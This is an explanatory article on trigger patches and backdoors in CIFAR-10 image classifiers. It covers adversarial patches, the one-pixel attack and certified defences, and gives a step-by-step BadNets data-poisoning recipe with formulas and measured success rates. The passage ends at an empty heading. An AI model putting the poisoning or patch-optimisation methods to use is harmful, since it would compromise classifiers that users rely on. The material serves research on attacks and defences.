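# Trigger patches on CIFAR-10 image classifiers: how they cause misclassification and change prediction confidence

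## What a trigger patch is, and the basic measures

A trigger patch is a small pattern of pixels that makes an image classifier give a wrong answer, usually one that an attacker chose in advance. For example, a neural network labels a photograph of a ship from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small colour images, as "ship". When someone adds a 3×3-pixel white square to the bottom right corner, the same network labels the picture "airplane". The square looks nothing like an airplane and covers nothing that a person would need to recognise the ship.

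The network behaves this way because the attacker tampered with its training. Such a network is called a backdoored classifier, to distinguish it from a clean classifier, which is the same kind of network trained on untouched data. White squares of this size are common in the research. *Mask and Restore* (2023), a paper on defending against these attacks, used white or coloured patches from a single pixel up to 3×3 pixels and altered 10% of the training images to create its backdoored classifiers.

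### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made it as a labelled subset of a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images, for totals of 50,000 and 10,000. The classes do not overlap, and the dataset excludes pickup trucks, which count as neither automobiles nor trucks. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. A classifier therefore receives an image as 3,072 numbers.

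According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, CIFAR-10 dates from 2009 and was first used to evaluate generative models, which produce images; researchers later adopted it as a classification benchmark. Much of its popularity comes from the fact that training on it takes little compute. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, estimates that thousands of research projects use it each year and that an ordinary training run of ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, takes about five minutes. His own method reaches 94% accuracy in 3.29 seconds, matching the human accuracy found in an informal test in 2011.

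Training speed matters more for backdoors than for most subjects, because each combination of trigger and poisoning rate (the share of training images that the attacker alters) requires training a new network. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained 11,120 backdoored models on three datasets to compare such combinations. Researchers also choose CIFAR-10 partly out of habit. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) follows earlier studies in using it. The dataset is also popular in neighbouring fields. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of attacks that copy a model, counted 38 papers that used CIFAR-10 and 21 that used the next most popular dataset.

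On CIFAR-10's small images, a 3×3 square covers 0.9% of the picture, but an 8×8 patch covers 6% and can hide the object altogether if it is in the wrong place. A wrong answer then shows only that the classifier could not see the object. For this reason, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, pasted their triggers in a corner on CIFAR-10 but at random positions on larger photographs. Results on CIFAR-10 may also not carry over to other datasets. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, found that most defences did markedly worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images twice as wide, than on CIFAR-10 and two other small datasets. Papers that use CIFAR-10 do not always keep the inputs at 32×32 either. Abad and colleagues enlarged the images to 128×128 to suit their networks.

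### From logits to a prediction

A classifier turns the 3,072 numbers into ten. As Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, set it out, each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the labels of the training images as closely as possible. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities p:

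pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Every probability lies between 0 and 1, and the ten add up to 1. The prediction is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit. Confidence is the probability of the predicted class.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plain ship image gets a logit of 6 for ship, 3 for airplane and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The exponentials are about 403 for ship, 20 for airplane and 1 for each of the others, so softmax gives ship 93.5% and airplane 4.7%. Now suppose the white square raises the airplane logit from 3 to 9 and changes no other logit. Airplane gets 95.2% and ship drops to 4.7%, although the ship logit is still 6. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a trigger can change the prediction without lowering the ship logit, by raising the airplane logit above it.

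The phrase "change in confidence" is ambiguous. In the same example, confidence rose only from 93.5% to 95.2%, but the predicted class changed from ship to airplane. The target probability, which is the probability of the class the attacker wants, rose from 4.7% to 95.2%. Researchers also use other measures, such as differences between logits. The formula doesn't ensure that 95 out of 100 answers given at 95% confidence are right.

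### Pasting the pattern into the image

One formula describes the white square and every other patch of this kind:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·t

Here x is the original image, t is the pattern and x′ is the image with the trigger. The mask m is 1 at each pixel where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, and multiplication is pixel by pixel. Saha and colleagues use the same formula with different letters.

A grey-blue water pixel in the corner of the ship image has red, green and blue values (40, 90, 140). Under the patch, the mask value m is 1, so the new pixel is 0·(40, 90, 140) + 1·(255, 255, 255), which is white. One pixel to the left of the patch, m is 0 and the water stays at (40, 90, 140). The 3×3 square overwrites nine pixels, or 27 of the image's 3,072 numbers, and leaves the rest unchanged. The attacker can move the patch by shifting the ones in the mask. Mask values between 0 and 1 would make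 the patch translucent. With m at 0.2, for example, the water pixel becomes (83, 123, 163), which is slightly paler.

When the mask contains only ones and zeros, the patch completely replaces the pixels beneath it. The same pattern goes onto an image of a ship, a frog or a truck. Better-known adversarial examples usually change every pixel of one particular image by an amount too small to notice. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that the change be invisible, reasoning that many systems run without anyone looking at each input.

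### Control of the input, control of the training

A pattern can cause misclassification for two quite different reasons, depending on what the attacker can control.

An attacker who controls only the input must find a pattern to which a trained, untampered classifier already responds. To make such a pattern, called an adversarial patch, the attacker adjusts the patch's pixels step by step to raise the target class's probability over many images. Brown and colleagues printed one as a sticker and placed it on a table beside a banana. VGG16, a widely used network, labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before the sticker was added and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. As a control, they pasted a picture of a real toaster into images. It was much less effective than the optimised patches, so the effect does not come simply from showing the classifier the target object.

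An attacker who controls the training data or the weights can instead pick any pattern and make the classifier respond to it, which is called a backdoor. He typically does this by adding the pattern to some training images and labelling them as the target class. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, a user hands the training to an outside company and accepts the finished network if it is accurate enough on images the company has never seen. The company may poison the data, change the training settings or write the weights by hand. Abad and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who can alter a small part of the training set and knows neither the network nor the training method. In both cases, the attacker still has to get the trigger into an image when the classifier is in use.

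Gu and colleagues published *BadNets* in August 2017, and Brown and colleagues published *Adversarial Patch* that December. Other researchers had already poisoned training sets and used specially patterned glasses to fool face recognition. *BadNets* used handwritten digits and traffic signs in its experiments, and *Adversarial Patch* used the larger photographs of ImageNet. Neither paper used CIFAR-10.

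### Why a plain square fools only one of two classifiers

In a clean classifier's training data, white corner pixels appear in images of ships, dogs and trucks alike. They carry almost no information about the class, so the classifier doesn't learn to associate them with airplanes. Adding nine white pixels shifts its logits slightly, which isn't enough to change the prediction when ship leads airplane by three points, as in the example above. In the backdoored classifier's training data, the altered images contained the white square and were labeled "airplane" whatever else they showed. The square was the best clue to those labels, and the easiest way to fit them was to raise the airplane logit steeply whenever the square was present.

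To test this, researchers can show the same patch to a clean classifier and a poisoned one. Saha and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with two-class networks for ten pairs of classes, such as bird and dog. Their trigger was an 8×8 patch of random colours in the corner. The clean networks correctly classified 100% of ordinary test images and 99.3% of source-class images with the patch. The poisoned networks correctly classified 97.1% of ordinary images and 18.2% of the patched ones. This is a strong result for a difficult version of the attack, in which the altered training images kept their correct labels and never visibly contained the patch. However, the networks had only two classes, the patch was fairly large, and the 18.2% is an average over pairs whose results differed a good deal.

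A patch can also lower the accuracy of a clean classifier. Gu and colleagues trained a network to give a random wrong answer when an image of a traffic sign contained a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The square reduced this network's accuracy from 86.4% to 1.3%. A clean network's accuracy also fell, from 90.0% to 82.0%, and by almost 16 points on speed-limit signs, presumably because the square hid part of the sign. An experiment that tests a patch only on the backdoored classifier cannot separate the backdoor's effect from the loss that the patch would cause in a clean one.

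### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two figures describe a backdoored classifier, one for ordinary images and one for images with the trigger.

Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the classifier gets right. For clean classifiers on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues report 93.65% with PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, and 96.56% with ViT-B/16, a larger network of a different design. The accuracy drop is the clean accuracy of a clean classifier minus that of a backdoored one with the same network and otherwise the same training. Abad and colleagues measured it for four networks. The CIFAR-10 figures below, in percent, compare clean training with a poisoning rate of 2%, the highest they tried.

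| Network | Clean classifier | Backdoored classifier | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 85.17 | 84.40 | 0.77 |
| GoogLeNet | 92.54 | 92.18 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-152 | 96.88 | 96.56 | 0.32 |
| VGG-19 | 93.02 | 92.77 | 0.25 |

These drops are tiny. For VGG-19, the drop is about half the standard deviation in accuracy between repeated runs of clean training, so it could be chance. The user in Gu and colleagues' scenario can't even measure the drop, because he has only one network and no clean one to compare it with. He therefore can't tell from a clean accuracy of 92.77% whether the network has a backdoor.

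Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class. If the target is airplane, excluding the 1,000 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set leaves 9,000 images. If the classifier labels 8,800 of them "airplane" when the square is added, the rate is 97.8%. A triggered ship classified as a truck is an error, but it does not count as a success because the attacker's target was airplane. The 1.3% in the traffic-sign experiment is accuracy on triggered images, not an attack success rate, because that attack had no single target.

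Counting only images from other classes can change the success rate considerably. Suppose a clean classifier has 94% accuracy, ignores the square completely, and spreads its errors evenly. It will mislabel about 60 of the 9,000 images from other classes as "airplane", a rate of 0.7%. If the airplane images are included, the 940 it labels correctly also count as successes, and the rate rises to 10% without any attack. Saha and colleagues exclude images of the target class in their test with many source classes. Abad and colleagues define the rate over a fully poisoned test set and don't mention excluding those images. They report rates of around 10% for small triggers in the middle of the image, where the attack mostly failed. On a dataset with ten balanced classes, a rate of 10% may well mean that the trigger had no effect.

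Attack success rate also does not measure confidence. A ship image misclassified as an airplane counts the same whether the classifier's confidence is 51% or 99.9%.

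## Patches optimised against an unmodified classifier

An attacker makes an adversarial patch by adjusting its pixels while the network's weights stay fixed. This is the reverse of training, which adjusts the weights while the images stay fixed. The attacker normally needs a copy of the network, which makes this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, he has no access to the network's internals.

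### How the optimisation works

Suppose the target class is airplane. The attacker collects images of other things, starts with an arbitrary patch and repeats four steps:

1. Draw an image at random, together with a position for the patch and perhaps a rotation and a size.
2. Paste the patch onto the image and run the classifier to get the probability of airplane.
3. Compute how the logarithm of that probability changes with each pixel of the patch (the gradient), and move every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises it.
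4. Set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 255 to 255, so that the patch remains a valid image.

Brown and colleagues wrote the aim of this procedure as one formula. In the notation of the pasting formula above, with y for the target class, it is:

t̂ = arg maxₜ E[ log p_y( A(t, x, l, r) ) ]

A applies r, a rotation and a change of size, to the pattern t and pastes the result onto image x at position l. E is the average over randomly drawn images, positions and transformations, and arg max picks the pattern with the highest average. Gradient ascent, the repeated small steps in the list, finds a good pattern but not necessarily the best one.

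The logarithm favours patches that work on every image over patches that work perfectly on only some. In an invented example, the classifier gives airplane a probability of 99% on half the images and 1% on the rest with one patch, and 50% on every image with another. Both average 50%, but the average logarithm is −2.31 for the first patch and −0.69 for the second, so the procedure favours the second.

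Averaging over images and positions lets an attacker make one patch and use it on images he has never seen. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) first optimised each patch for a single image at a single position. Shifting such a patch by one pixel restored the original prediction with high confidence, and the patch also failed on other images unless they moved a border of the surrounding image with it. They then drew a new position and a new image from a set of 100 at every step, and these patches worked on images outside that set.

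### Early results on large photographs

*Adversarial Patch* and *LaVAN* attacked classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, which have a thousand possible labels. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown and colleagues optimised one patch jointly against five networks, and another against each network alone. For a black-box test, they optimised a patch on four of the networks and tried it on the fifth. They measured success at each patch size on 400 test images, with the patch at random positions.

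According to Karmon and colleagues' account of those results, a white-box patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time, while a patch disguised as a tie-dye peace sign had to cover about 35%. On a CIFAR-10 image, 10% is roughly a 10×10 pixel square, but the same proportion may not be enough there.

Karmon and colleagues used much smaller patches, 42×42 pixels on images of 299×299, or about 2% of the area. They placed them near the corners to avoid covering the main object, and attacked a single network, Inception v3. Instead of maximising the target's log-probability, they maximised the target's logit minus the logit of the class that the network favoured. The log-probability flattens out as the attack succeeds. When airplane's probability is 4.7%, a small rise in its logit raises the log-probability by 0.95 times as much, but at 95.2% by only 0.05 times as much.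 The difference between the two logits does not flatten out, and they report that using it made the optimisation faster.

Patches were made for 14 target classes, and each was pasted onto 100 new images. With valid pixel values, the network chose the target class in 74.1% of cases, and in 28.3% of cases it did so with at least 90% confidence. When the values could go outside the valid range, these figures rose to 89% and 43%. A patch with out-of-range values cannot be printed or saved as an ordinary image, so 74.1% is the fairer figure for an attack.

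Success also depended heavily on the target class. On pictures of bananas, the valid patch for "baseball" succeeded 98% of the time and the one for "volcano" 6%. Karmon and colleagues suspect that classes recognisable from local texture are easier targets than classes with a large overall shape, but 14 targets are too few to confirm this.

It is less clear why these patches work. Brown and colleagues suggested that a classifier, which has to give one label to a scene with several objects, learns to pick out the most prominent one, and that the patch is more prominent than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by using gradients to compute which pixel changes would undo the misclassification. Many of those pixels were outside the patch, and in some images almost none were inside it. This is evidence against the suggestion, but not decisive, because a gradient measures the effect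 of small changes, and a patch could determine the label even if small changes to it made little difference.

### One pixel on CIFAR-10

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers by changing only one of an image's 1,024 pixels, which could be set to any colour. The attack requires a new search for every image, so it does not produce a reusable patch.

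The search uses differential evolution, a method that needs only the probabilities the classifier returns. Each candidate solution consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. The search begins with 400 random candidates. In every round it produces 400 new ones by taking one candidate and adding half the difference between two others:

xᵢ(g+1) = x_r1(g) + 0.5·(x_r2(g) − x_r3(g))

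Here g is the round number, and r1, r2 and r3 are three different candidates picked at random. Each new candidate replaces its predecessor if it gives the target class a higher probability. The search runs for at most 100 rounds.

Su and colleagues used the original CIFAR-10 test set and another from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. The Kaggle set has 300,000 images, many of them blurred, rotated or containing bad pixels. In the table, success means that altering one pixel changed the predicted class to any other class, and confidence is the average probability of the new class in successful attacks. All figures are percentages, from samples of 500 images.

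| Network | Kaggle: success | Kaggle: confidence | Original: success | Original: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.71 | 79.40 | 22.60 | 56.57 |
| Network in Network | 71.66 | 75.02 | 35.20 | 60.08 |
| VGG16 | 63.53 | 67.67 | 31.40 | 53.58 |

The paper's best-known figures, 67.97% success and 74.03% confidence, are averages over the three networks on the Kaggle images. Other figures circulate because the paper went through several versions. Su and colleagues give 68.36% and 73.22% in another version, and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, quotes 70.97% and 97.47%. The attack succeeded on between 23% and 35% of images in the original CIFAR-10 test set, although Brown and colleagues wrote when citing it that one pixel is enough to fool classifiers on most CIFAR-10 images.

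The two halves of the table differ in more than image quality. The Kaggle sample included images that the networks had already misclassified, and such images probably lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change is enough to change the prediction. On the original set, Su and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images, as did *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019). They also retrained the networks with small modifications. The Kaggle search continued until confidence in the target class passed 90%, while the search on the original set stopped once the target overtook the original class, so the two confidence columns are not comparable.

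An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer succeeds much less often. On the original test set, changing one pixel made the classifier predict a chosen class in 3.41% of attempts on the all-convolutional network, 4.78% on Network in Network and 5.63% on VGG16. These rates are the ones to compare with an attack success rate as defined above. The attack succeeds more often between similar classes. For example, it is far easier to get a cat classified as a dog than as an automobile.

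Results with random single-pixel changes also suggest that many of the Kaggle images were easy to flip. These changes succeeded on 49.70% of images with the all-convolutional network, 41.72% with Network in Network and 15.57% with VGG16. However, the paper describes the number of random tries both as 100 per image and as equal to the 80,000 evaluations of the evolutionary search. The all-convolutional network and Network in Network were remarkably fragile on these images if 100 tries were enough, but the result is less surprising if it took 80,000.

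### A constant patch with a separate trigger

An ordinary adversarial patch causes an error whenever it is in the picture. In *PatchBackdoor*, Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2023) optimised a patch that is always in view but has little effect until a second pattern appears. The attack is intended for a fixed camera that always has a wall or a car bonnet in the frame, where someone could attach a printed patch. The attacker needs read access to the network's weights but does not change them or the training data. The network behaves like a backdoored one only when the patch is in view.

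The optimisation minimises a weighted sum of two losses, where a loss is a number that grows as the output moves away from the desired one:

α·L_clean + (1 − α)·L_attack

L_clean compares the classifier's outputs on an image with and without the constant patch. L_attack compares the target class with the output on an image that has both the patch and the trigger. Because L_clean uses the classifier's own outputs as the standard, the attacker needs no labelled images. Setting α to 0 leaves only L_attack, which produces an ordinary adversarial patch. Yuan and colleagues found that an α of 0.5 usually works well.

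On CIFAR-10, the patch was a strip 7 pixels wide along the top and left edges, with the picture shrunk to fit the remaining corner. The trigger was a 3×3 white square next to the strip. The drop is in percentage points, and the other figures are percentages.

| Network | Clean accuracy without patch | Clean accuracy with patch | Drop | Success with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 93.61 | 83.41 | 10.20 | 95.91 |
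| ResNet50 | 94.26 | 84.01 | 10.25 | 95.53 |
| VGG16 | 93.65 | 79.00 | 14.65 | 93.11 |

Across the paper's three datasets, the attack's success rate ranged from 93% to 99%. Yuan and colleagues count every misclassified triggered image as a success. This somewhat overstates the attack's strength, because VGG16 already misclassifies 21% of images with the strip in place but without the trigger.

The loss of clean accuracy is far larger than the fraction of a point that Abad and colleagues measured for poisoned networks. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, the same method lowered clean accuracy by 0 to 7 points. Yuan and colleagues think the loss is greater on CIFAR-10 because a small image leaves few pixels in which to encode the patch's behaviour. A strip 7 pixels wide along two edges contains 399 pixels, or 1,197 adjustable numbers. These have to preserve the network's answers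 on ordinary images and also produce the target class when the trigger appears, a task that poisoning can spread over millions of weights.

The strip also fills 39% of the frame, so the original 32×32 image has to shrink to 25×25 pixels. Widening the strip would add adjustable numbers but shrink the picture further. Even on Imagenette, clean accuracy began to fall when the strip was wider than about 40 pixels, and a CIFAR-10 image has far fewer pixels to lose.

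How well a patch works also depends on the particular network. In a test with ResNet50 on Imagenette, Yuan and colleagues removed 90% of the network's weights and retrained the rest. A patch made for the original network then succeeded 11.4% of the time, down from 98.0%. Training the complete network further did not weaken the attack.

### Patch attacks and certified defences in 2025 and 2026

Recent attack research mostly uses images larger than CIFAR-10's. *IAP* (2025), for example, tested hard-to-notice patches covering 14% of the image on ImageNet and on faces. Results on these larger images vary greatly between networks. When *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) applied ready-made patches to ImageNet classifiers, accuracy fell from 66.62% to 10.45% for SqueezeNet, a small older network, but only from 85.10% to 82.68% for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

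Transformers are still vulnerable, however. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked one on 500 CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224×224 pixels. A 16×16 patch, 0.5% of the image, reduced its accuracy to 67.2%, and a 32×32 patch, 2% of the image, reduced it to 0.8%. At CIFAR-10's original resolution, the larger patch would be less than 5 pixels wide and cover about 21 pixels. The enlargement helped the attacker by providing 1,024 pixels to set in the same area, so the result doesn't show that a 5×5 patch on an unenlarged image would do the same damage.

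CIFAR-10 still appears regularly in work on certified defences, which aim to prove that no patch up to a given size can change the classifier's prediction. The standard method is *PatchCleanser* (2021), which uses a set of masks arranged so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes its two rounds. In the first, the defence applies one mask at a time and classifies each masked image. If all the predictions agree, it returns that prediction. If they differ, it applies every mask again to each masked image that gave a minority prediction, and accepts that prediction only if it stays the same under all the second masks.

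Suppose a clean image of a ship gets the label "ship" under every possible pair of masks, and an attacker then adds a patch. One mask covers the patch completely. Under that mask, the patched image is identical to the clean one, so it gets the label "ship" with or without a second mask. If the patched image gets the label "airplane" under a different mask, adding the mask that covers the patch changes the label to "ship". The defence therefore returns "ship" whatever the patch contains.

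Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the defence classifies correctly and for which such a proof holds. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured it for PatchCleanser on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. With a vision transformer, certified accuracy was 94.3% against patches covering 0.4% of the image and 89.1% against patches covering 2.4%. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the undefended network's 99.0%. Clipped BagNet, an older defence, had a certified accuracy of only 9.3% against the larger patches and a clean accuracy of 84.2%.

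Lyu and colleagues report still higher figures, 97.7% and 96.4%, for their own method, which needs only one round of masking. Every possible patch lies under exactly six of its masks. If the classifier's answers on the masked images differ and one class appears exactly six times, the method returns that class. Otherwise it returns the most common answer. This seems to leave a gap, because a patch that changed most of the answers to "airplane" but left seven as "ship" would make the method return "airplane". A certificate has to exclude that possibility, so these figures need independent checking before anyone relies on them.

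PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, restored accuracy on the images with 32×32 patches from 0.8% to 91.0%. It could not certify any of the answers it had corrected, because its proof starts from a clean image and these images already contained a patch. Zhou and colleagues designed MRCert to certify answers on such images by using up to four masks at once. It certified 46.6% of the images on which the attack had worked, but its accuracy on the whole patched set was 82.4%, lower than PatchCURE's.

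All these guarantees also require a classifier that is accurate on masked images, so an owner who wants a certificate may have to retrain the network first. Lyu and colleagues used networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on pictures with blanked-out regions. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to normally trained traffic-sign classifiers and certified 1.7% of images with one network and 4.8% with another. Training with masks raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%.

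Most certificates also assume a single patch. *SpaNN* (2025), which tested patch detection on CIFAR-10 and other datasets, found that splitting the same attacked area into several patches made attacks on image classifiers more effective. According to Zhou and colleagues, PatchCURE cannot certify any 224×224 image against two patches of 48×48 pixels or more.

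## Planting a trigger through poisoned training data

An attacker who can alter the training data does not need an optimised patch. *BadNets*, by Gu and colleagues, sets out the standard way to plant a trigger, and many later attacks change only one part of it.

### The BadNets recipe

The attack has five steps:

1. Choose a trigger and a target class, such as a 3×3 white square and "airplane".
2. Pick a small share of the training images and paste the trigger onto each of them.
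3. Change the labels of those images to "airplane", whatever they show.
4. Train the network as usual on the altered and unaltered images together.
5. Test the network on ordinary images to get its clean accuracy, and on images with the trigger to get the attack success rate.

This is a dirty-label attack because the altered images have wrong labels. An attacker who only supplies data carries out the first three steps, and the victim unknowingly carries out the fourth.

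Papers differ on what happens to the original images. Gu and colleagues added altered copies to the training set and kept every original with its correct label. In the definition in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the altered images replace the originals. When the attacker adds copies, the network trains on the same ship twice, once labeled "ship" without the square and once labeled "airplane" with it. The square is the only difference between the two images.

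*BadNets* used handwritten digits for its simplest experiments. For some of them, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size or the number of images per training step before the network would fit the poisoned data. An attacker who only supplies data can't change these settings. Gu and colleagues also checked that the corner where they put the trigger was always dark in the original digits, so no ordinary image could set off the backdoor. But some CIFAR-10 photographs have plain white backgrounds, and a backdoored classifier might respond to a white corner in an unaltered photograph.

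### The training loss

Training looks for the weights that make a loss as small as possible. The usual loss for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the image's label. Poisoning leaves this rule alone and changes only the images and labels that go into it:

L(θ) = Σ₍ₓ,c₎ in C [ −log p_c(x; θ) ] + Σₓ in P [ −log p_y(x′; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights. C is the set of clean training images, each with its correct class c, and P is the set of images the attacker picked. As before, x′ is the image x with the trigger and y is the target class.

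If a network gives the plain ship from the first section a 93.5% probability of being a ship, its loss on that image is about 0.07. Before the white square has any effect, the network gives the same ship with the square a 4.7% probability of being an airplane. Since the poisoned image is labeled "airplane", its loss is about 3.07, 45 times as large. Once the network responds to the square and the airplane probability reaches 95.2%, that loss falls to about 0.05, which lowers the second sum. The first sum barely changes, because few clean images contain the square.

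Gu and colleagues compare this with a system built from separate parts, in which one network classifies the image, another checks for the trigger, and a final stage picks which answer to return. The attacker cannot build such a system, because the user specifies the network's layers. Poisoned training instead finds weights that let a single ordinary network both classify images and detect the trigger.

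### A worked example

The 3×3 square covers 0.9% of an image. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker adds it to 500 of the 50,000 training images. Drawing these evenly from the nine classes other than airplane would take 55 or 56 images from each, just over 1% of the class.

The effect on the target class is much larger. There are 5,000 real airplanes in the training set, and the attacker adds 500 images of other things with white squares. The class now has 5,500 images, of which 500, or 9.1%, are poisoned. In general, for a dataset with K classes of equal size and a poisoning rate r, the poisoned share of the target class is:

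K·r / (1 + K·r)

The table applies this to CIFAR-10, where K is 10.

| Poisoning rate | Altered images | Images labelled "airplane" | Altered share of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 5,050 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 500 | 5,500 | 9.1% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50.0% |

The altered images' share of the target class depends as much on the number of classes as on the poisoning rate. CIFAR-100 also has 50,000 training images, but they are divided among 100 classes, so each class has only 500. Adding 500 altered images to the 500 genuine ones in the target class would make half of that class altered.

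These shares also indicate how easily a person could find the attack. At a 1% poisoning rate, someone looking through the images labelled "airplane" will find that about one in eleven shows something else, such as a frog or a truck.

### Measured results on CIFAR-10

In *TEN-GUARD*, Hossain and Oates (2024) trained one of the larger collections of backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers to test a method of telling backdoored networks from clean ones. They trained 550 ResNet-18 models, half of them clean and half backdoored. For the backdoored half, they put a white patch on 10% of the training images in each class. The clean models averaged 92.12% accuracy. The backdoored models averaged 90.78% on ordinary images, with an attack success rate of 98.89%.

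Newer experiments with patches give similar success rates. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, used a 3×3 patch of random colours at a randomly chosen position that stayed fixed throughout each attack. They trained ten clean and ten backdoored ResNet-18 models. Zhu and colleagues ran the BadNets attack on WRN-16-1, a small residual network. Accuracies and success rates in the table are percentages.

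| Experiment | Poisoning rate | Accuracy of clean classifier | Clean accuracy of backdoored classifier | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and Oates | 10% | 92.12 | 90.78 | 98.89 |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.1% | 91.61 | 91.59 | 99.92 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 10% | 91.19 | 90.46 | 99.93 |

In the 2025 experiment, only 50 altered images were enough to make the trigger work almost every time, and clean accuracy fell by 0.02 points. The two experiments with a 10% poisoning rate had larger but still small losses of 1.34 and 0.73 points. All three used different patches, networks and training settings, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the poisoning rate.

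A backdoor can also survive when someone retrains part of the network for another task. Gu and colleagues tested this with a backdoored classifier for American traffic signs. They kept its convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and retrained the rest on clean images of Swedish signs. The backdoor was weaker after retraining, but the trigger still lowered accuracy on Swedish signs from 74.9% to 61.6%. In a network retrained from a clean American classifier, accuracy fell only from 72.7% to 70.2% when the trigger was added.

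### One target, one source or a different answer for every class

In an all-to-one attack, the usual kind on CIFAR-10, the classifier labels triggered images of every class as a single target class, such as "airplane". The attacker can produce other behaviour by changing which training images to alter and how to label them.

In a one-to-one attack, the attacker poisons images from a single source class. For example, he might put the square only on ships and label those images "airplane", so that the network should classify a triggered ship as an airplane but a triggered frog as a frog. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of a source digit and a different target digit, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. For every pair, the network gave the attacker's chosen label on at least 99.91% of triggered images.

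On CIFAR-10, a one-to-one trigger often affects other classes too. Yang and colleagues measured this collateral damage as the share of triggered images from outside the source and target classes that the network assigns to the target class. With their 3×3 patch on 0.1% of the training images, the attack succeeded on 92.16% of source-class images, but collateral damage was 54.27%. This is probably because the training data contains no triggered images from other classes with their correct labels, such as a triggered frog labelled "frog". A network that labels every patched image as an airplane therefore fits the data about as well as one that labels only patched ships that way.

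Yang and colleagues therefore added such counterexamples by putting the patch on another 0.1% of the training images, taken from the remaining classes, and keeping the correct labels. The attack's success rate hardly changed, at 92.11%, while collateral damage fell to 24.55% and clean accuracy dropped from 91.84% to 90.85%. Counterexamples worked better for a single-pixel trigger at a 3% rate, where collateral damage fell from 36.38% to 4.26%. That attack used 1,500 counterexamples, compared with 50 for the patch, which may explain why it was more selective.

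An all-to-all attack trains the network to label each triggered image as the class after its true one. On CIFAR-10, a triggered airplane would become an automobile, a triggered automobile a bird, and so on, with trucks becoming airplanes. The network still has to recognise the object, because the correct class determines which wrong answer to give. If it mistakes a triggered cat for a dog, it will probably answer "frog", the class after dog, when the attacker wanted "deer". Success therefore depends on how well the network classifies ordinary images. Gu and colleagues used a digit classifier that was 99.5% accurate, and their all-to-all attack failed on only 0.56% of triggered digits. The attack is likely to fail more often on CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks misclassify several percent of images.

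### Fainter patterns

An attacker can make the trigger harder to see by blending it into the image, using mask values between 0 and 1. The rest of the method stays the same, including the wrong labels.

Yang and colleagues tested a 3×3 patch of random colours with a mask value of 0.2, so no colour value could change by more than 51 of the 255 levels. The attack succeeded on 96.86% of triggered images, and the model's clean accuracy was 91.48%, but the attack used 2,500 poisoned images (a 5% poisoning rate), compared with 50 for the solid patch. Yang and colleagues were looking for the lowest rate at which each attack still worked well, so this suggests that a faint patch needs many more poisoned examples. Zhu and colleagues report 98.63% success for a blended attack at a 10% poisoning rate.

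Other triggers add a fixed amount to the image's own colours. Yang and colleagues added 75 to one pixel's red, green and blue values, which would turn the grey-blue water pixel (40, 90, 140) into (115, 165, 215). With 0.5% of the training images altered, this trigger succeeded on 91.28% of test images. Without poisoning, one-pixel changes are far less effective, even when the attacker searches for a pixel to change instead of using a fixed one. Su and colleagues' search made clean CIFAR-10 classifiers predict a chosen wrong class in only 3% to 6% of attempts.

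### Why correct labels weaken the attack

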